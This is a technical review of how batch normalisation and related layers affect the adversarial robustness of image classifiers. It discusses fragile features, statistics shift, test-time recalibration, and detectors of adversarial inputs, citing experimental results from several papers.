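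This shows that BN makes fragile features much easier to learn, but not whether it favours them in particular. A network without BN trains less well in general and may fail on fragile features simply because they are harder to learn. Benz and colleagues accept that the shift results from better optimisation, but two of their comparisons suggest that stable training is not enough to produce it. Shortcut connections, which also stabilise training, had little lasting effect on their measure of robustness. Fixup gave almost the same clean accuracy as BN and a better score on that measure.

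#### Local gradient similarity

The measure compares the gradient of the loss at an image $x$ with the gradient at a nearby point $x+\nu$, where $\nu$ is usually Gaussian noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(x)\cdot\nabla_x L(x+\nu)}{\|\nabla_x L(x)\|\,\|\nabla_x L(x+\nu)\|}\right].$$

The score equals 1 if the gradient keeps its direction under small changes to the image, and falls towards 0 if those changes turn it in an unrelated direction. Under standard training, the score declined as training went on and was much lower with BN than without it. When Benz and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded a high score, robust accuracy rose substantially.

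A high score is still a poor definition of robust features. The classifier that averages 100 fragile features is linear, so the gradient of its loss points in the same direction for every image with the same label. Its score is therefore exactly 1, yet the attack reduces its accuracy to 0.1%. The score measures how straight the loss surface is near an image. A straighter surface seems to go with robustness in trained image classifiers, but the score cannot identify which features a network uses.

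Benz and colleagues also found that attacks generated on networks without normalisation transfer better. On ImageNet, adversarial images from ResNet-50 fooled an Inception network 34.2% of the time when ResNet-50 had BN and 72.1% when it did not. They attribute this to robust features, which different networks are more likely to share. This also partly explains why images from the VGG without BN did more damage to nearly every target in Galloway and colleagues' transfer test.

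### Adversarial tuning of the BN layers alone

If BN leads a network to rely on fragile features, adjusting BN's scales and offsets might also reduce that reliance, because a small scale nearly switches a channel off. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) tried this in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, using a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Starting from either a network with standard training or random filters, they trained only the BN layers, which hold 0.15% of the parameters, on adversarial inputs and froze everything else. The perturbation budget was 8/255 in both training and testing.

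| Filters | What adversarial training changed | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nothing | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| Standard training | BN statistics | 93.6 | 0.1 |
| Standard training | Scales and offsets | 22.9 | 14.7 |
| Standard training | Statistics, scales and offsets | 70.3 | 29.5 |
| Random | Statistics, scales and offsets | 56.7 | 2.0 |
| Learned adversarially | The whole network | 82.3 | 41.6 |

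Tuning the BN layers of a network that had standard training gave it about 71% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training. Random filters gave almost no robust accuracy, even though they supported 56.7% clean accuracy. Standard training must therefore produce some filters that are useful for robust classification, alongside those that an attack can exploit.

Walter and colleagues passed adversarial inputs through the network to update only its running means and variances, and the network remained defenceless. This is evidence against the view that mismatched statistics are the main reason a standard network fails under attack.

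Scales and offsets alone did much worse than scales, offsets and statistics together. This is surprising because scales and offsets can compensate for any fixed mean and variance, so in principle they could reproduce the better network. The difference must come from the training process or from a mismatch between the statistics used in training and testing.

Walter and colleagues examined $m = \gamma/\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+\kappa}$, the fixed factor by which BN multiplies each channel at test time. Tuning lowered a layer's mean $m$ by 0.177 on average. They interpret this as the network switching off some fragile channels. This evidence is indirect, because the mean would also fall if some factors became more negative, which would reverse those channels instead of removing them.

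Other researchers have used partial adversarial training, in which only some layers learn from adversarial inputs, to compare the roles of different layers. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, 2022) reports that all layers contribute but that those near the input matter more. Zeise and Vlaar applied this method to BN in a 2025 workshop paper, *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*. They adversarially pretrained part of the network and varied how they optimised the BN layers, to see how this affected robustness and interacted with other design choices. These experiments measure how much influence BN layers have, but testing whether the network would be more robust without them requires a comparison like that of Galloway and colleagues.

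### A lower bound on sensitivity

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, offer a mathematical reason for fragility. The Lipschitz constant of a network $F$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(F) = \sup_{X\neq Y}\frac{\|F(X)-F(Y)\|_F}{\|X-Y\|_F}.$$

Here each input is a whole batch, written as a matrix with one row per example and one column per channel. The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each layer multiplies the matrix by the layer's weights and then applies BN, which divides every column by its length. The basic version does not subtract the mean, but Soleymani and colleagues extend the result to include this step.

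They prove that for every depth $m$ there are weights for which

$$\mathrm{Lip}(F) \ge C\,e^{\gamma m},$$

where $C$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants ($\gamma$ is not the scale here). The weights are orthogonal, meaning that they only rotate or reflect the data and never stretch it. There are no ReLUs either, so the growth comes entirely from the way normalisation acts between rotations.

#### How a small difference grows

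In an illustrative batch of two examples, one channel has the values 1 and 0, and a second has 0.1 and 0. BN divides the second channel by its length, 0.1, which turns it into 1 and 0, the same as the first. If a perturbation changes the second channel to 0.1 and 0.01, its length is still about 0.1, so BN turns it into 0.995 and 0.0995, and the change of 0.01 grows to about 0.1.

BN magnifies the difference because the channel had a small variance. The next layer can rotate the data so that another channel has a small variance, and BN then magnifies the difference again.

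The proof uses the rank of the matrix, which is the number of linearly independent columns. In the clean batch above, both columns are multiples of (1, 0), so the rank is 1. Neither rotating the data nor rescaling columns can increase the rank, so it stays at 1 through every layer. The perturbed batch has rank 2. With suitable weights, its columns turn further apart at each layer until they point in clearly different directions. The perturbed batch's output is then far from every matrix of rank 1, including the output for the clean batch.

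Soleymani and colleagues also show that this can change a prediction. If a linear classifier follows the last layer, a perturbation whose size shrinks exponentially with depth can make it misclassify an input that it previously classified correctly by a comfortable margin.

#### From the theorem to trained networks

The theorem proves that such weights exist, but the growth is rare even in a network that has them. In a numerical test with two channels, Soleymani and colleagues chose each rotation to separate the columns as much as possible. The distance between the specially constructed inputs grew exponentially with depth, but for random pairs of nearby inputs the magnification hardly grew, even at the 95th percentile. The result could still be relevant to adversarial inputs, because an attacker looks for exceptional directions, but it is not evidence that training produces such weights.

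They looked for the effect in a trained 56-layer residual network (ResNet56) with BN, using CIFAR-10. An image can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each weighted by a number called a singular value. In CIFAR-10 images, a few of the 32 patterns hold most of the energy. Noise added independently to each pixel brings in new patterns, while noise added only to the singular values reweights the patterns already there. As the rank argument predicts, independent pixel noise did more harm, lowering accuracy, confidence and margins much more than singular-value noise of the same energy. Noise that varied only by row or by column was also more harmful than singular-value noise. Small networks with BN gave similar results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

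These perturbations are structured noise rather than gradient-based attacks. The experiment also compares types of noise only in networks with BN. A network without BN might be just as sensitive to pixel noise, which adds fine detail that natural images lack. The rank in the experiment is that of a single image's pixel grid, whereas the theorem concerns a matrix of examples and channels.

The theorem also assumes that BN computes its statistics from the batch it receives. A deployed network normally uses running statistics, so it scales clean and perturbed inputs identically, whatever their rank. Such a network can still be very sensitive if many of its stored variances are small, because BN then multiplies those channels by large factors. Small perturbations in directions where clean data hardly vary would then grow from layer to layer. The bound doesn't establish that trained networks have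 many small stored variances, which would have to be measured.

### BN helps when all training inputs are adversarial

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*. They compared networks with and without BN under several kinds of adversarial training. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for a convolutional network with 17 million parameters and for an 18-layer residual network, with the budget used in testing:

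| Training | Network | Budget | Clean, no BN (%) | Clean, BN (%) | AutoAttack, no BN (%) | AutoAttack, BN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only | Convolutional | 8/255 | 65.05 | 75.52 | 34.54 | 39.44 |
| Adversarial-only | Convolutional | 16/255 | 38.89 | 54.20 | 16.87 | 22.49 |
| Adversarial-only | Residual | 16/255 | 55.84 | 66.44 | 21.33 | 24.26 |
| TRADES | Residual | 16/255 | 67.26 | 70.42 | 17.34 | 17.18 |
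| Mixed | Residual | 16/255 | 81.07 | 51.34 | 16.47 | 12.46 |

Under adversarial-only training, BN improved both clean and robust accuracy in every comparison. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.4 during training, the convolutional network without BN failed to train, while the one with BN reached 94.06% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3.

Sridhar and colleagues attribute the gains to more stable training. With BN, the gradients were smaller, the loss surface was less sharply curved, and the mean and variance of activations in the deepest layer varied less from batch to batch. BN also helped most where training was hardest, at large budgets and in small networks. On MNIST, it raised the PGD accuracy of their smallest network from 92.90% to 97.04%, and that of the largest by half a point.

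These results do not contradict those of Galloway and colleagues, who trained only on clean inputs. Benz and colleagues found that BN reduced robustness after standard training but had no effect on it after adversarial-only training. They explain that adversarial training already discourages fragile features. BN still makes optimisation easier, but the network gains nothing from learning features that the training attack can reverse.

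The size of the benefit is less certain. Sridhar and colleagues removed BN but did not redesign the network to train well without it, so their comparison may exaggerate how much adversarial training needs normalisation. Wang and colleagues used architectures designed to work without normalisation layers.

The paper's claim that BN "universally improves" performance is also too strong, given its own results for the residual network. BN made no difference to robustness under TRADES, whose loss combines clean and adversarial inputs, and it reduced both clean and adversarial accuracy under mixed training. Sridhar and colleagues accept the two-domain hypothesis as the reason.

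Fragile features may be another reason. In mixed training, the clean loss rewards such features again, and normalisation may help the network learn them. This could explain why Zhang and colleagues saw a near-total loss of robustness with instance normalisation and shared parameters, which the two-domain hypothesis cannot explain. Instance normalisation was also the most harmful kind in six of Benz and colleagues' seven cases, but not in the one closest to Zhang and colleagues' experiment, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

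The mixed-training results are also hard to compare across papers. With one BN and perturbations of 16/255, Zhang and colleagues' network kept its clean accuracy but had almost no robustness, while Sridhar and colleagues' network lost much of its clean accuracy but kept some robustness. If Sridhar and colleagues passed clean and adversarial batches through the network separately, each batch had suitable statistics during training, but the running statistics used at test time suited neither type of input, which would lower clean accuracy in particular.

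Sridhar and colleagues obtained better results with interval bound propagation, which also combines a clean and a robust loss. It calculates the range of values that each activation could take under any perturbation within the budget, without running an attack, and trains the network on the worst case, which yields a guaranteed accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, BN raised the guaranteed accuracy from 25.26% to 27.14% and clean accuracy from 46.12% to 48.55%. BN here takes its statistics from the clean batch and applies them to the bounds as well. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that mixed training might also work if BN normalised both clean and adversarial inputs with the statistics of only one of them.

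## How large the shift is in a network with fixed parameters

Sridhar and colleagues suggest that BN could normalise both clean and adversarial inputs with the statistics of one. This should do little harm if the two sets of statistics are nearly equal, whereas a large difference would support the two-domain hypothesis. The best-known comparisons changed the network as well as the inputs, so they don't isolate the effect of the inputs.

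### Inputs and parameters both move the statistics

Let $s(\theta, D)$ be the mean of a channel when inputs $D$ pass through a network with parameters $\theta$. Suppose adversarial inputs $A$ pass through parameters $\theta_a$, and clean inputs $C$ through $\theta_c$. The difference between the two means has two parts:

$$s(\theta_a, A) - s(\theta_c, C) = \big[s(\theta_a, A) - s(\theta_a, C)\big] + \big[s(\theta_a, C) - s(\theta_c, C)\big].$$

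The first bracket is the shift that the attack causes in a fixed network. The second is the effect of the parameters on clean inputs, which does not depend on the attack.

In a Dual BN network, the second bracket can be large because each branch has its own scales and offsets. Suppose one BN layer has a scale of 1 in the clean branch and 1.5 in the adversarial branch, with offsets of zero. Even if both branches receive the same images, the activations after the ReLU and a filter without a bias term are 1.5 times as large in the adversarial branch. The next BN layer stores a mean 1.5 times as large and a variance 2.25 times as large for that branch. Xie and Yuille's plot of running statistics therefore shows the sum of the two brackets.

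Wang and colleagues trained two 26-layer residual networks on ImageNet, one on clean images and one on adversarial images, and plotted the running mean and variance of each channel in the fifteenth layer. The two clouds of points differ clearly, which they take as evidence that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions. But the two networks also have different weights, because adversarial training changes the filters. The clouds could therefore differ even if the statistics for both networks were computed on clean images.

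### Recalibrating the statistics

Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects in an 18-layer residual network that they had trained with Dual BN on CIFAR-10. They left the trained parameters alone and computed new running statistics:

1. Pass clean images through the branch with the adversarial scales and offsets, updating the running mean and variance.
2. Repeat for several epochs, until the averages settle.
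3. Do the same with adversarial images in the branch with the clean scales and offsets.

Together with the two original sets, this gives statistics for every pairing of inputs with scales and offsets. Zhang and colleagues plotted them for 20 random channels of an early BN layer. The original comparison showed the gap that Xie and Yuille had found. Clean and adversarial inputs had similar statistics when they went through the same scales and offsets, while the statistics for a single set of inputs lay far apart when the scales and offsets differed. In this layer, most of the original gap came from the parameters.

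Zhang and colleagues calculated the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of statistics in each layer. With the adversarial scales and offsets, the distance was almost zero in every layer for both the mean and the standard deviation. The scales and offsets of the two branches differed clearly in every layer.

These distances could understate the shift in other networks, or in the same network at test time. The layer-wise plot covers only the adversarial scales and offsets, and adversarial training had made that branch more resistant to perturbations. An attack probably causes smaller changes inside a network that resists it.

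The choice of distance matters too. For two lists of $n$ numbers, the simplest Wasserstein distance sorts both lists and averages the gaps between matching entries:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}| .$$

If Zhang and colleagues applied the distance to a layer's channel means in this way, it would stay at zero if two channels swapped means. The plot of 20 channels doesn't have this weakness, but it covers only one layer.

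The recalibration may also hide some of the shift. If it works as BN does in training, each layer normalises with the statistics of the current batch, which removes any change in mean and variance before the next layer. The distances then measure only the shift that arises between one BN layer and the next. A deployed network uses stored statistics, so a shift passes through each BN layer and can build up with depth.

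### Swapping the statistics at test time

A distance near zero does not say whether the remaining gap affects the classifier. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept each branch's scales and offsets, replaced its statistics, and attacked the resulting network:

| Scale and offset | Statistics from | PGD-10 at 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack at 8/255 (%) | PGD-10 at 16/255 (%) | AutoAttack at 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
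| Adversarial | Adversarial inputs, same branch | 51.33 | 46.19 | 31.67 | 22.51 |
| Adversarial | Clean inputs, same branch | 51.75 | 46.55 | 32.73 | 24.40 |
| Adversarial | Clean inputs, other branch | 17.1 | 9.16 | 10.02 | 9.80 |
| Clean | Clean inputs, same branch | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clean | Adversarial inputs, same branch | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the network uses the adversarial scales and offsets, normalising adversarial inputs with statistics from clean inputs works slightly better than using statistics from adversarial inputs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial inputs need their own statistics at test time.

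The third row also uses statistics from clean inputs, but takes them from the clean branch, where different scales and offsets had shaped the activations. Robustness collapses, and at 16/255 the network does no better than random guessing among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues give no clean accuracy for this combination, so the network may classify clean inputs poorly too.

With the clean scales and offsets, no choice of statistics gives meaningful robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scales and offsets, not the statistics, determine whether a branch is robust at test time.

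One of their other networks, which has separate statistics but a shared scale and offset, does not fit this conclusion. Its two sets of running statistics can differ only because of the inputs, so they need no recalibration. Switching from the adversarial to the clean set barely changes the network's robustness at 8/255 but destroys it at 16/255.

A fixed network can therefore have a gap that matters a great deal, and training may have created it. When only the statistics distinguish the two kinds of input, gradient descent can produce filters that push those statistics apart and so give each task its own mode. In a network with Dual BN, the scales and offsets already provide these separate modes. The size of the shift therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the attack, and the near-zero distances apply to one kind of training.

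### Adversarial inputs and random noise in a standard network

Zhang and colleagues also measured an 18-layer network trained only on clean images, which has no defence against attacks. They compared the shift from adversarial perturbations with the shift from random noise of the same size:

| Size | Accuracy under random noise (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| 8/255 | 92.7 | 0.00 |
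| 16/255 | 86.6 | 0.00 |

At a perturbation size of 16/255, the Wasserstein distance from the clean statistics was about the same for noise and for the attack. Yet the noise lowered accuracy by only 7.4 points, while the attack reduced it from 94% to zero. This distance therefore hardly reflects whatever makes the predictions fail under attack.

This result does not show that the shift is small, because noise of 16/255 can itself move the statistics appreciably. Zhang and colleagues compare the attack with noise, not with the size of shift that would disturb BN.

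*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* found a systematic shift in the same kind of network. It passed PGD versions of the CIFAR-10 validation images through a 20-layer residual network with standard training, then subtracted each channel's stored mean and variance from those of each batch. The parameters were fixed, so different scales and offsets cannot explain the differences. Chance variation between batches cannot explain them either, because the same channels tended to be off in the same way each time. Replacing the stored statistics with those of the attacked batch raised accuracy under attack, so the shift probably affects accuracy under attack in that network.

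The paper does not include equivalent plots for clean validation batches or noisy ones. Clean batches might also deviate from the running averages in some channels, for example because those averages come from augmented training images. If Zhang and colleagues are right about noise, random perturbations might produce similar deviations.

*Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* (Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae, 2023), the journal version, describes a shift in the output of the BN layers, whereas the preprint describes a shift in their input. When BN uses stored statistics, a shift in the input also appears in the output.

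### Why the average can hide the damage

The channel mean and variance combine all the images in a batch, while a classifier depends on how activations differ between classes. For example, a channel might respond to one of ten equally common classes, with a mean activation of 1 for that class, 0 for the other nine, and a variance of 1 within every class. Over the whole dataset, its mean is then 0.1 and its variance is $1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 1.09$.

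An attack could lower the activation by 0.9 on images of that class and raise it by 0.1 on all others, so that every class has a mean of 0.1. The channel's overall mean would still be 0.1, and its variance would fall to 1, a change of about 8%. If the activations had the same distribution around the mean in every class, the channel would no longer carry any information about the class. Noise that changed the variance by 8% could leave the class means as far apart as before.

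This case is milder than the earlier construction, in which an attack reversed every prediction without changing any moment, and it doesn't require features to balance exactly. A channel can lose everything it contributed with only a small change in variance.

Comparing each clean image with its own adversarial version avoids the cancellation. If $d$ is the change in an activation, then

$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] = (\mathbb{E}[d])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d).$$

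In the example, $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is zero, but the mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}[d^2]$, is 0.09, all of it from the variance of $d$. A measure based on $\mathbb{E}[d^2]$ can therefore distinguish an attack from noise when the channel means cannot.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, used a measure of this kind. Let $z_k(x)$ be the $D_k$ activations of layer $k$ for a clean image $x$, and let $x'$ be the changed image. Apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, they calculated

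$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\|_2^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}.$$

$A_k$ is the factor by which the squared change grows from one layer to the next. For each layer, Yun and colleagues estimated an upper bound on $A_k$ from harmless changes: random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. They tested four convolutional networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On average, growth exceeded the bound in at least one layer for 3.57% of the harmless changes and 87.51% of the attacks. The largest step accounted for 70% of the total growth under attack.

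The low rate for harmless changes is partly a result of the method, since the bounds come from changes of the same kind. Crops and flips also alter the pixels far more than an attack does, which leaves less room for the change to grow. Noise is the fairest comparison, but the 3.57% average combines it with the other harmless changes. The contrast is still large, and it doesn't conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding, because an attack can resemble noise in the channel moments but differ considerably from it in the change to each image.

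### Detecting attacks from activation statistics

If adversarial inputs leave a trace in the activations, a detector could use it to reject them. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* found such a trace in directions along which clean activations hardly vary. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions from the most variation to the least, to compare the first fully connected layer's activations for 50,000 clean ImageNet images with those for 4,000 adversarial ones.

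Along the leading 500 to 700 directions, adversarial inputs varied less than clean ones. Along the last 1,000 to 1,500, they varied more, and some lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean. The variance of a single channel $j$ mixes all these directions:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_j) = \sum_k v_{jk}^2\,\lambda_k ,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $v_{jk}$ is the channel's share in it. If a direction supplies 0.01% of a channel's variance and the attack multiplies the standard deviation along it by five, the channel's variance rises by only 0.24%. BN's statistics would barely register a change that is glaring in the right direction.

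A classifier that used the low-variance directions distinguished adversarial inputs from clean ones with more than 99% accuracy. It was abandoned because those directions contribute almost nothing to the network's prediction, so an attacker who knew about the classifier could remove the adversarial signal from them and still cause the error.

Its final detector instead treats the positions in one image's feature map as a sample. For each filter, it records the smallest and largest activation, the quartiles and a summary of the PCA projections, and it applies a chain of simple classifiers to successive layers. The detector reached 90.7% accuracy on a 16-layer VGG network and 83.4% on AlexNet, an older and shallower network. Because these statistics describe a single image, they can differ between clean and adversarial inputs even if the batch means agree. In AlexNet's first layer, adversarial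 images had less extreme activations than clean ones, which suggests that the attack weakened strong responses. Such an attack need not produce the larger variances that Xie and Yuille saw.

#### Stronger attacks, and attackers who know the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods and found that an attacker who takes the detector into account can defeat all of them. A stronger attack defeated the detector based on filter statistics even without taking it into account. On CIFAR-10, the detector's first stage caught 56% of the adversarial inputs and wrongly flagged 40% of the clean ones, which makes it of little use. Carlini and Wagner used smaller images than the original paper, so the attack alone doesn't explain the drop in performance from the original results.

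They also tested for broader statistical differences by comparing two whole sets of images with maximum mean discrepancy, a general test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It detected no difference on CIFAR-10, even with all 10,000 test images. Zhou and colleagues later succeeded with batches of ten by using a network's features and a different test, so a general-purpose method can miss a difference that exists.

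Another detector uses a class-conditional measure of how close an input's last hidden activations are to those of training images from the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial inputs scored as more typical than the clean images they came from. An attack can succeed without producing unusual activations by moving an image's activations into the region where those of another class normally lie.

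Carlini and Wagner warn against trusting results from MNIST. PCA on the pixels separated clean from adversarial digits there, but only because the border pixels of clean images are almost always exactly zero. On CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared.

Yun and colleagues' detector is much stronger than these early ones. It uses small networks trained on clean data to reconstruct the intermediate activations from the last layer, since it has no clean original to compare the input with. It also checks how stable the output is. The detector separated AutoAttack inputs from clean CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly when the attackers were unaware of it.

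Attackers who knew about the detector did far better. Yun and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it caused an error and escaped detection. At a budget of 8/255, with the detector set to flag 5% of clean images, the system withstood attacks on between 20.7% and 23.4% of the images it had classified correctly. Attackers could therefore cause an undetected error on more than three quarters of those images. Ordinary attacks commonly leave a detectable trace because they are not designed to avoid leaving one.

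Adding the detector to an adversarially trained classifier raised the figure to between 93.3% and 93.6%, but this result needs further testing. Yun and colleagues found that the changes that cause an error usually conflict with those that reduce the reconstruction score, which makes the combined attack harder to optimise. Carlini and Wagner had shown that a poorly chosen attack objective can make a detector look much safer than it is, and Yun and colleagues call for stronger attacks.

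### Transformers with layer normalisation

In a transformer, layer normalisation computes a separate mean and variance for each token over that token's channels. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of these statistics for clean and adversarial inputs. The closest measurements are of the direction of the token vectors.

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 clean images with their adversarial versions in a 12-layer vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial classification tokens, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed high in the first three layers, declined gradually over the next six and dropped sharply in the last three, where the adversarial token came to resemble that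 of the attacker's target image. The patch tokens changed similarly, although the outputs of the residual connections, which add a block's input to its result, remained more alike.

The late drop occurs partly because the attack adjusts the image until its final representation matches the target's. An attack on the loss might produce a different profile. The result also provides little information about the statistics that layer normalisation uses, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. Layer normalisation removes differences in length too, so it cannot correct the difference in direction between the two tokens in the last layers.

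The means and variances may also be poor indicators in transformers because a few very large values can dominate them. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied these "massive activations", which are orders of magnitude larger than the rest of a representation and depend little on the input. Suppose a token has 768 channels, one fixed at 100 and the others with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance across all the channels is about 14, almost all of it from the single large value. If an attack raises the variance of the other channels by 50%, the token's variance rises by less than 4%.

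This calculation is an illustration, since Fahradyan and colleagues did not compare clean and adversarial statistics. They did find that setting the four largest activations in a small vision transformer to zero reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 39.8% to 21.9%, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 38.8%. Zeroing the largest four also reduced accuracy on clean inputs from 71.9% to 59.4%, so it harmed the network's general performance as well as its resistance to attacks.

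## Running, batch and re-estimated statistics at test time

If adversarial inputs fool a network because BN normalises them with the wrong mean and variance, supplying better values should restore its accuracy. Researchers can test this without retraining the filters, scales or offsets. The results depend on the kind of perturbation and on whether the attacker takes the correction into account.

### A mismatch within adversarial training

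After standard training, the batch statistics BN uses in training are usually close to the running statistics it uses at test time. Xie and Yuille checked whether this also holds after adversarial-only training, where both describe adversarial inputs. They took 20 random channels from one block of their ResNet-152 and compared the running statistics with those of two random mini-batches. The means were almost equal, but the variances differed in some channels.

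Two mini-batches cannot show whether these variances were consistently off or merely fluctuated. Either way, the network's normalisation at test time differs slightly from the one it trained with. Xie and Yuille removed the difference by switching BN to running statistics for the last 10 of the 110 training epochs, so that the trainable parameters could adjust to them:

| Training | PGD-2000, batch statistics throughout (%) | PGD-2000, running statistics at the end (%) |
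|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Mixed, Dual BN, adversarial branch | 38.3 | 39.9 |
| Mixed, Dual BN, adversarial branch, logit pairing | 35.3 | 38.1 |

The gains of 3.0, 1.6 and 2.8 points require no extra training time. They are much smaller than the 18.3 points that Xie and Yuille gained by removing clean images from mixed training, so this mismatch is unlikely to be the main reason that mixed training with one BN fails.

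### Which statistics the attack uses

Adversarial training involves a choice that standard training does not. The attack needs the network's gradients, and these differ between batch and running statistics.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes a current recipe for certified training, which produces networks whose robustness an algorithm can prove. The attack uses the current running statistics, and the training loss then uses the batch statistics of the finished adversarial inputs. Clean inputs enter the running statistics only during a one-epoch warm-up, so these statistics describe adversarial inputs almost entirely. The guaranteed ranges in the loss also use the adversarial batch statistics, whereas Sridhar and colleagues used those of the clean batch.

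If the attack uses running statistics, each image's perturbation depends on that image alone, and half-finished adversarial images stay out of the running averages. However, the attack then targets a slightly different network from the one the optimiser updates. Rebuffi and colleagues avoided this mismatch in one experiment by using running statistics in the adversarial branch throughout training.

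### Replacing stored statistics with those of the test batch

*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* describes the most direct test of the correction. Its experiments took networks with standard training, computed each channel's mean and variance from the test batch itself, and used these in place of the stored values. Batches held 128 images, and nothing else in the network changed. The table shows the results for an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet and a 20-layer one on the other datasets:

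| Dataset | Budget | Clean, stored (%) | Clean, batch (%) | PGD, stored (%) | PGD, batch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 7.7 | 69.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 1.5 | 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 7.3 | 18.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 4.4 | 19.0 |

Accuracy under attack rose on every dataset, even where clean accuracy fell. The gain varied with the architecture. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 29.1% to 55.1% for a 50-layer residual network, but only from 53.7% to 57.6% for a 16-layer VGG.

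According to the abstract, the adversarial vulnerability of BN "disappears" with these statistics. That is too strong if it refers to the network's whole vulnerability, since PGD still lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.2% to 46.6%, but it could refer only to the extra vulnerability that BN causes. In the paper's other results for the same 20-layer network, accuracy under PGD was 29.0% without normalisation, 30.1% with layer normalisation and 39.0% with Fixup. Undoing the harm from BN should bring accuracy to roughly this level, but batch statistics raised it above all three, so something else probably contributed to the gain.

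These comparisons also do not fully support the paper's claim that the alternatives "always outperform" BN. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a loss based on score differences, Fixup kept 17.9% and BN 23.7%.

### What the attacker knew

The paper does not specify which statistics the network used while PGD generated the perturbations. Switching from stored to batch statistics changes the function the network computes, so if PGD attacked the network with stored statistics, the perturbations were not optimised against the network that was tested.

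The gradients show what such an attack would miss. With stored statistics, the normalised activation $u_i = (x_i-\hat\mu)/\hat\sigma$ depends only on $x_i$, so its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $1/\hat\sigma$ and its derivative with respect to any other activation is zero. With batch statistics, and leaving out the tiny constant $\kappa$, every activation affects every other:

$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - \frac{1}{m} - \frac{u_i u_j}{m}\right),$$

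where $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the number of activations in the channel.

The last two terms are tiny for any one pair of activations, but they add up over a batch. If an attack raises every activation in a channel by half a standard deviation, normalising with stored statistics preserves the whole shift, while normalising with batch statistics removes it. An attacker who ignores these terms may therefore waste effort on changes that the normalisation cancels. With the terms included, the attacker can look for changes that remain after normalisation, such as lowering a channel for one class and raising it for another.

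The rise from 23.1% to 46.6% could therefore mean either that the wrong statistics caused much of the damage, or that the attack was less effective because it was not made for the network with batch statistics. Running PGD against that network would distinguish the two explanations, since accuracy should stay high only if the first is correct.

Related experiments favour the second explanation. Replacing only the statistics gave no meaningful robustness to Walter and colleagues' standard network or to the clean branch of Zhang and colleagues' Dual BN networks. Xie and Yuille fine-tuned the BN layers of a standard ImageNet network on adversarial images and measured 0% accuracy against PGD-2000. These experiments don't settle the question, because the new statistics stayed fixed during the attack and the attack budgets were larger (8/255 to 16/255, compared with about 5/255 for CIFAR-10 in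 the table above).

The preprint also tests the prediction that switching to batch statistics helps less when the running statistics already include adversarial inputs. On CIFAR-10, the switch raised PGD accuracy by 102% after standard training and by 31% after training on both clean and adversarial inputs. But these gains are relative, and adversarial training normally raises the starting accuracy. An increase of 23.5 points is a 102% gain from 23.1%, but would be only a 52% gain from 45%.

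### RobustNorm

Batch statistics are of little use when test images arrive a few at a time. In the preprint's experiments, accuracy with BN fell towards zero as the test batch shrank. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* therefore proposes a different layer, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the range instead of the standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i-\mu}{r^{\,p}}, \qquad r = \max_i x_i - \min_i x_i .$$

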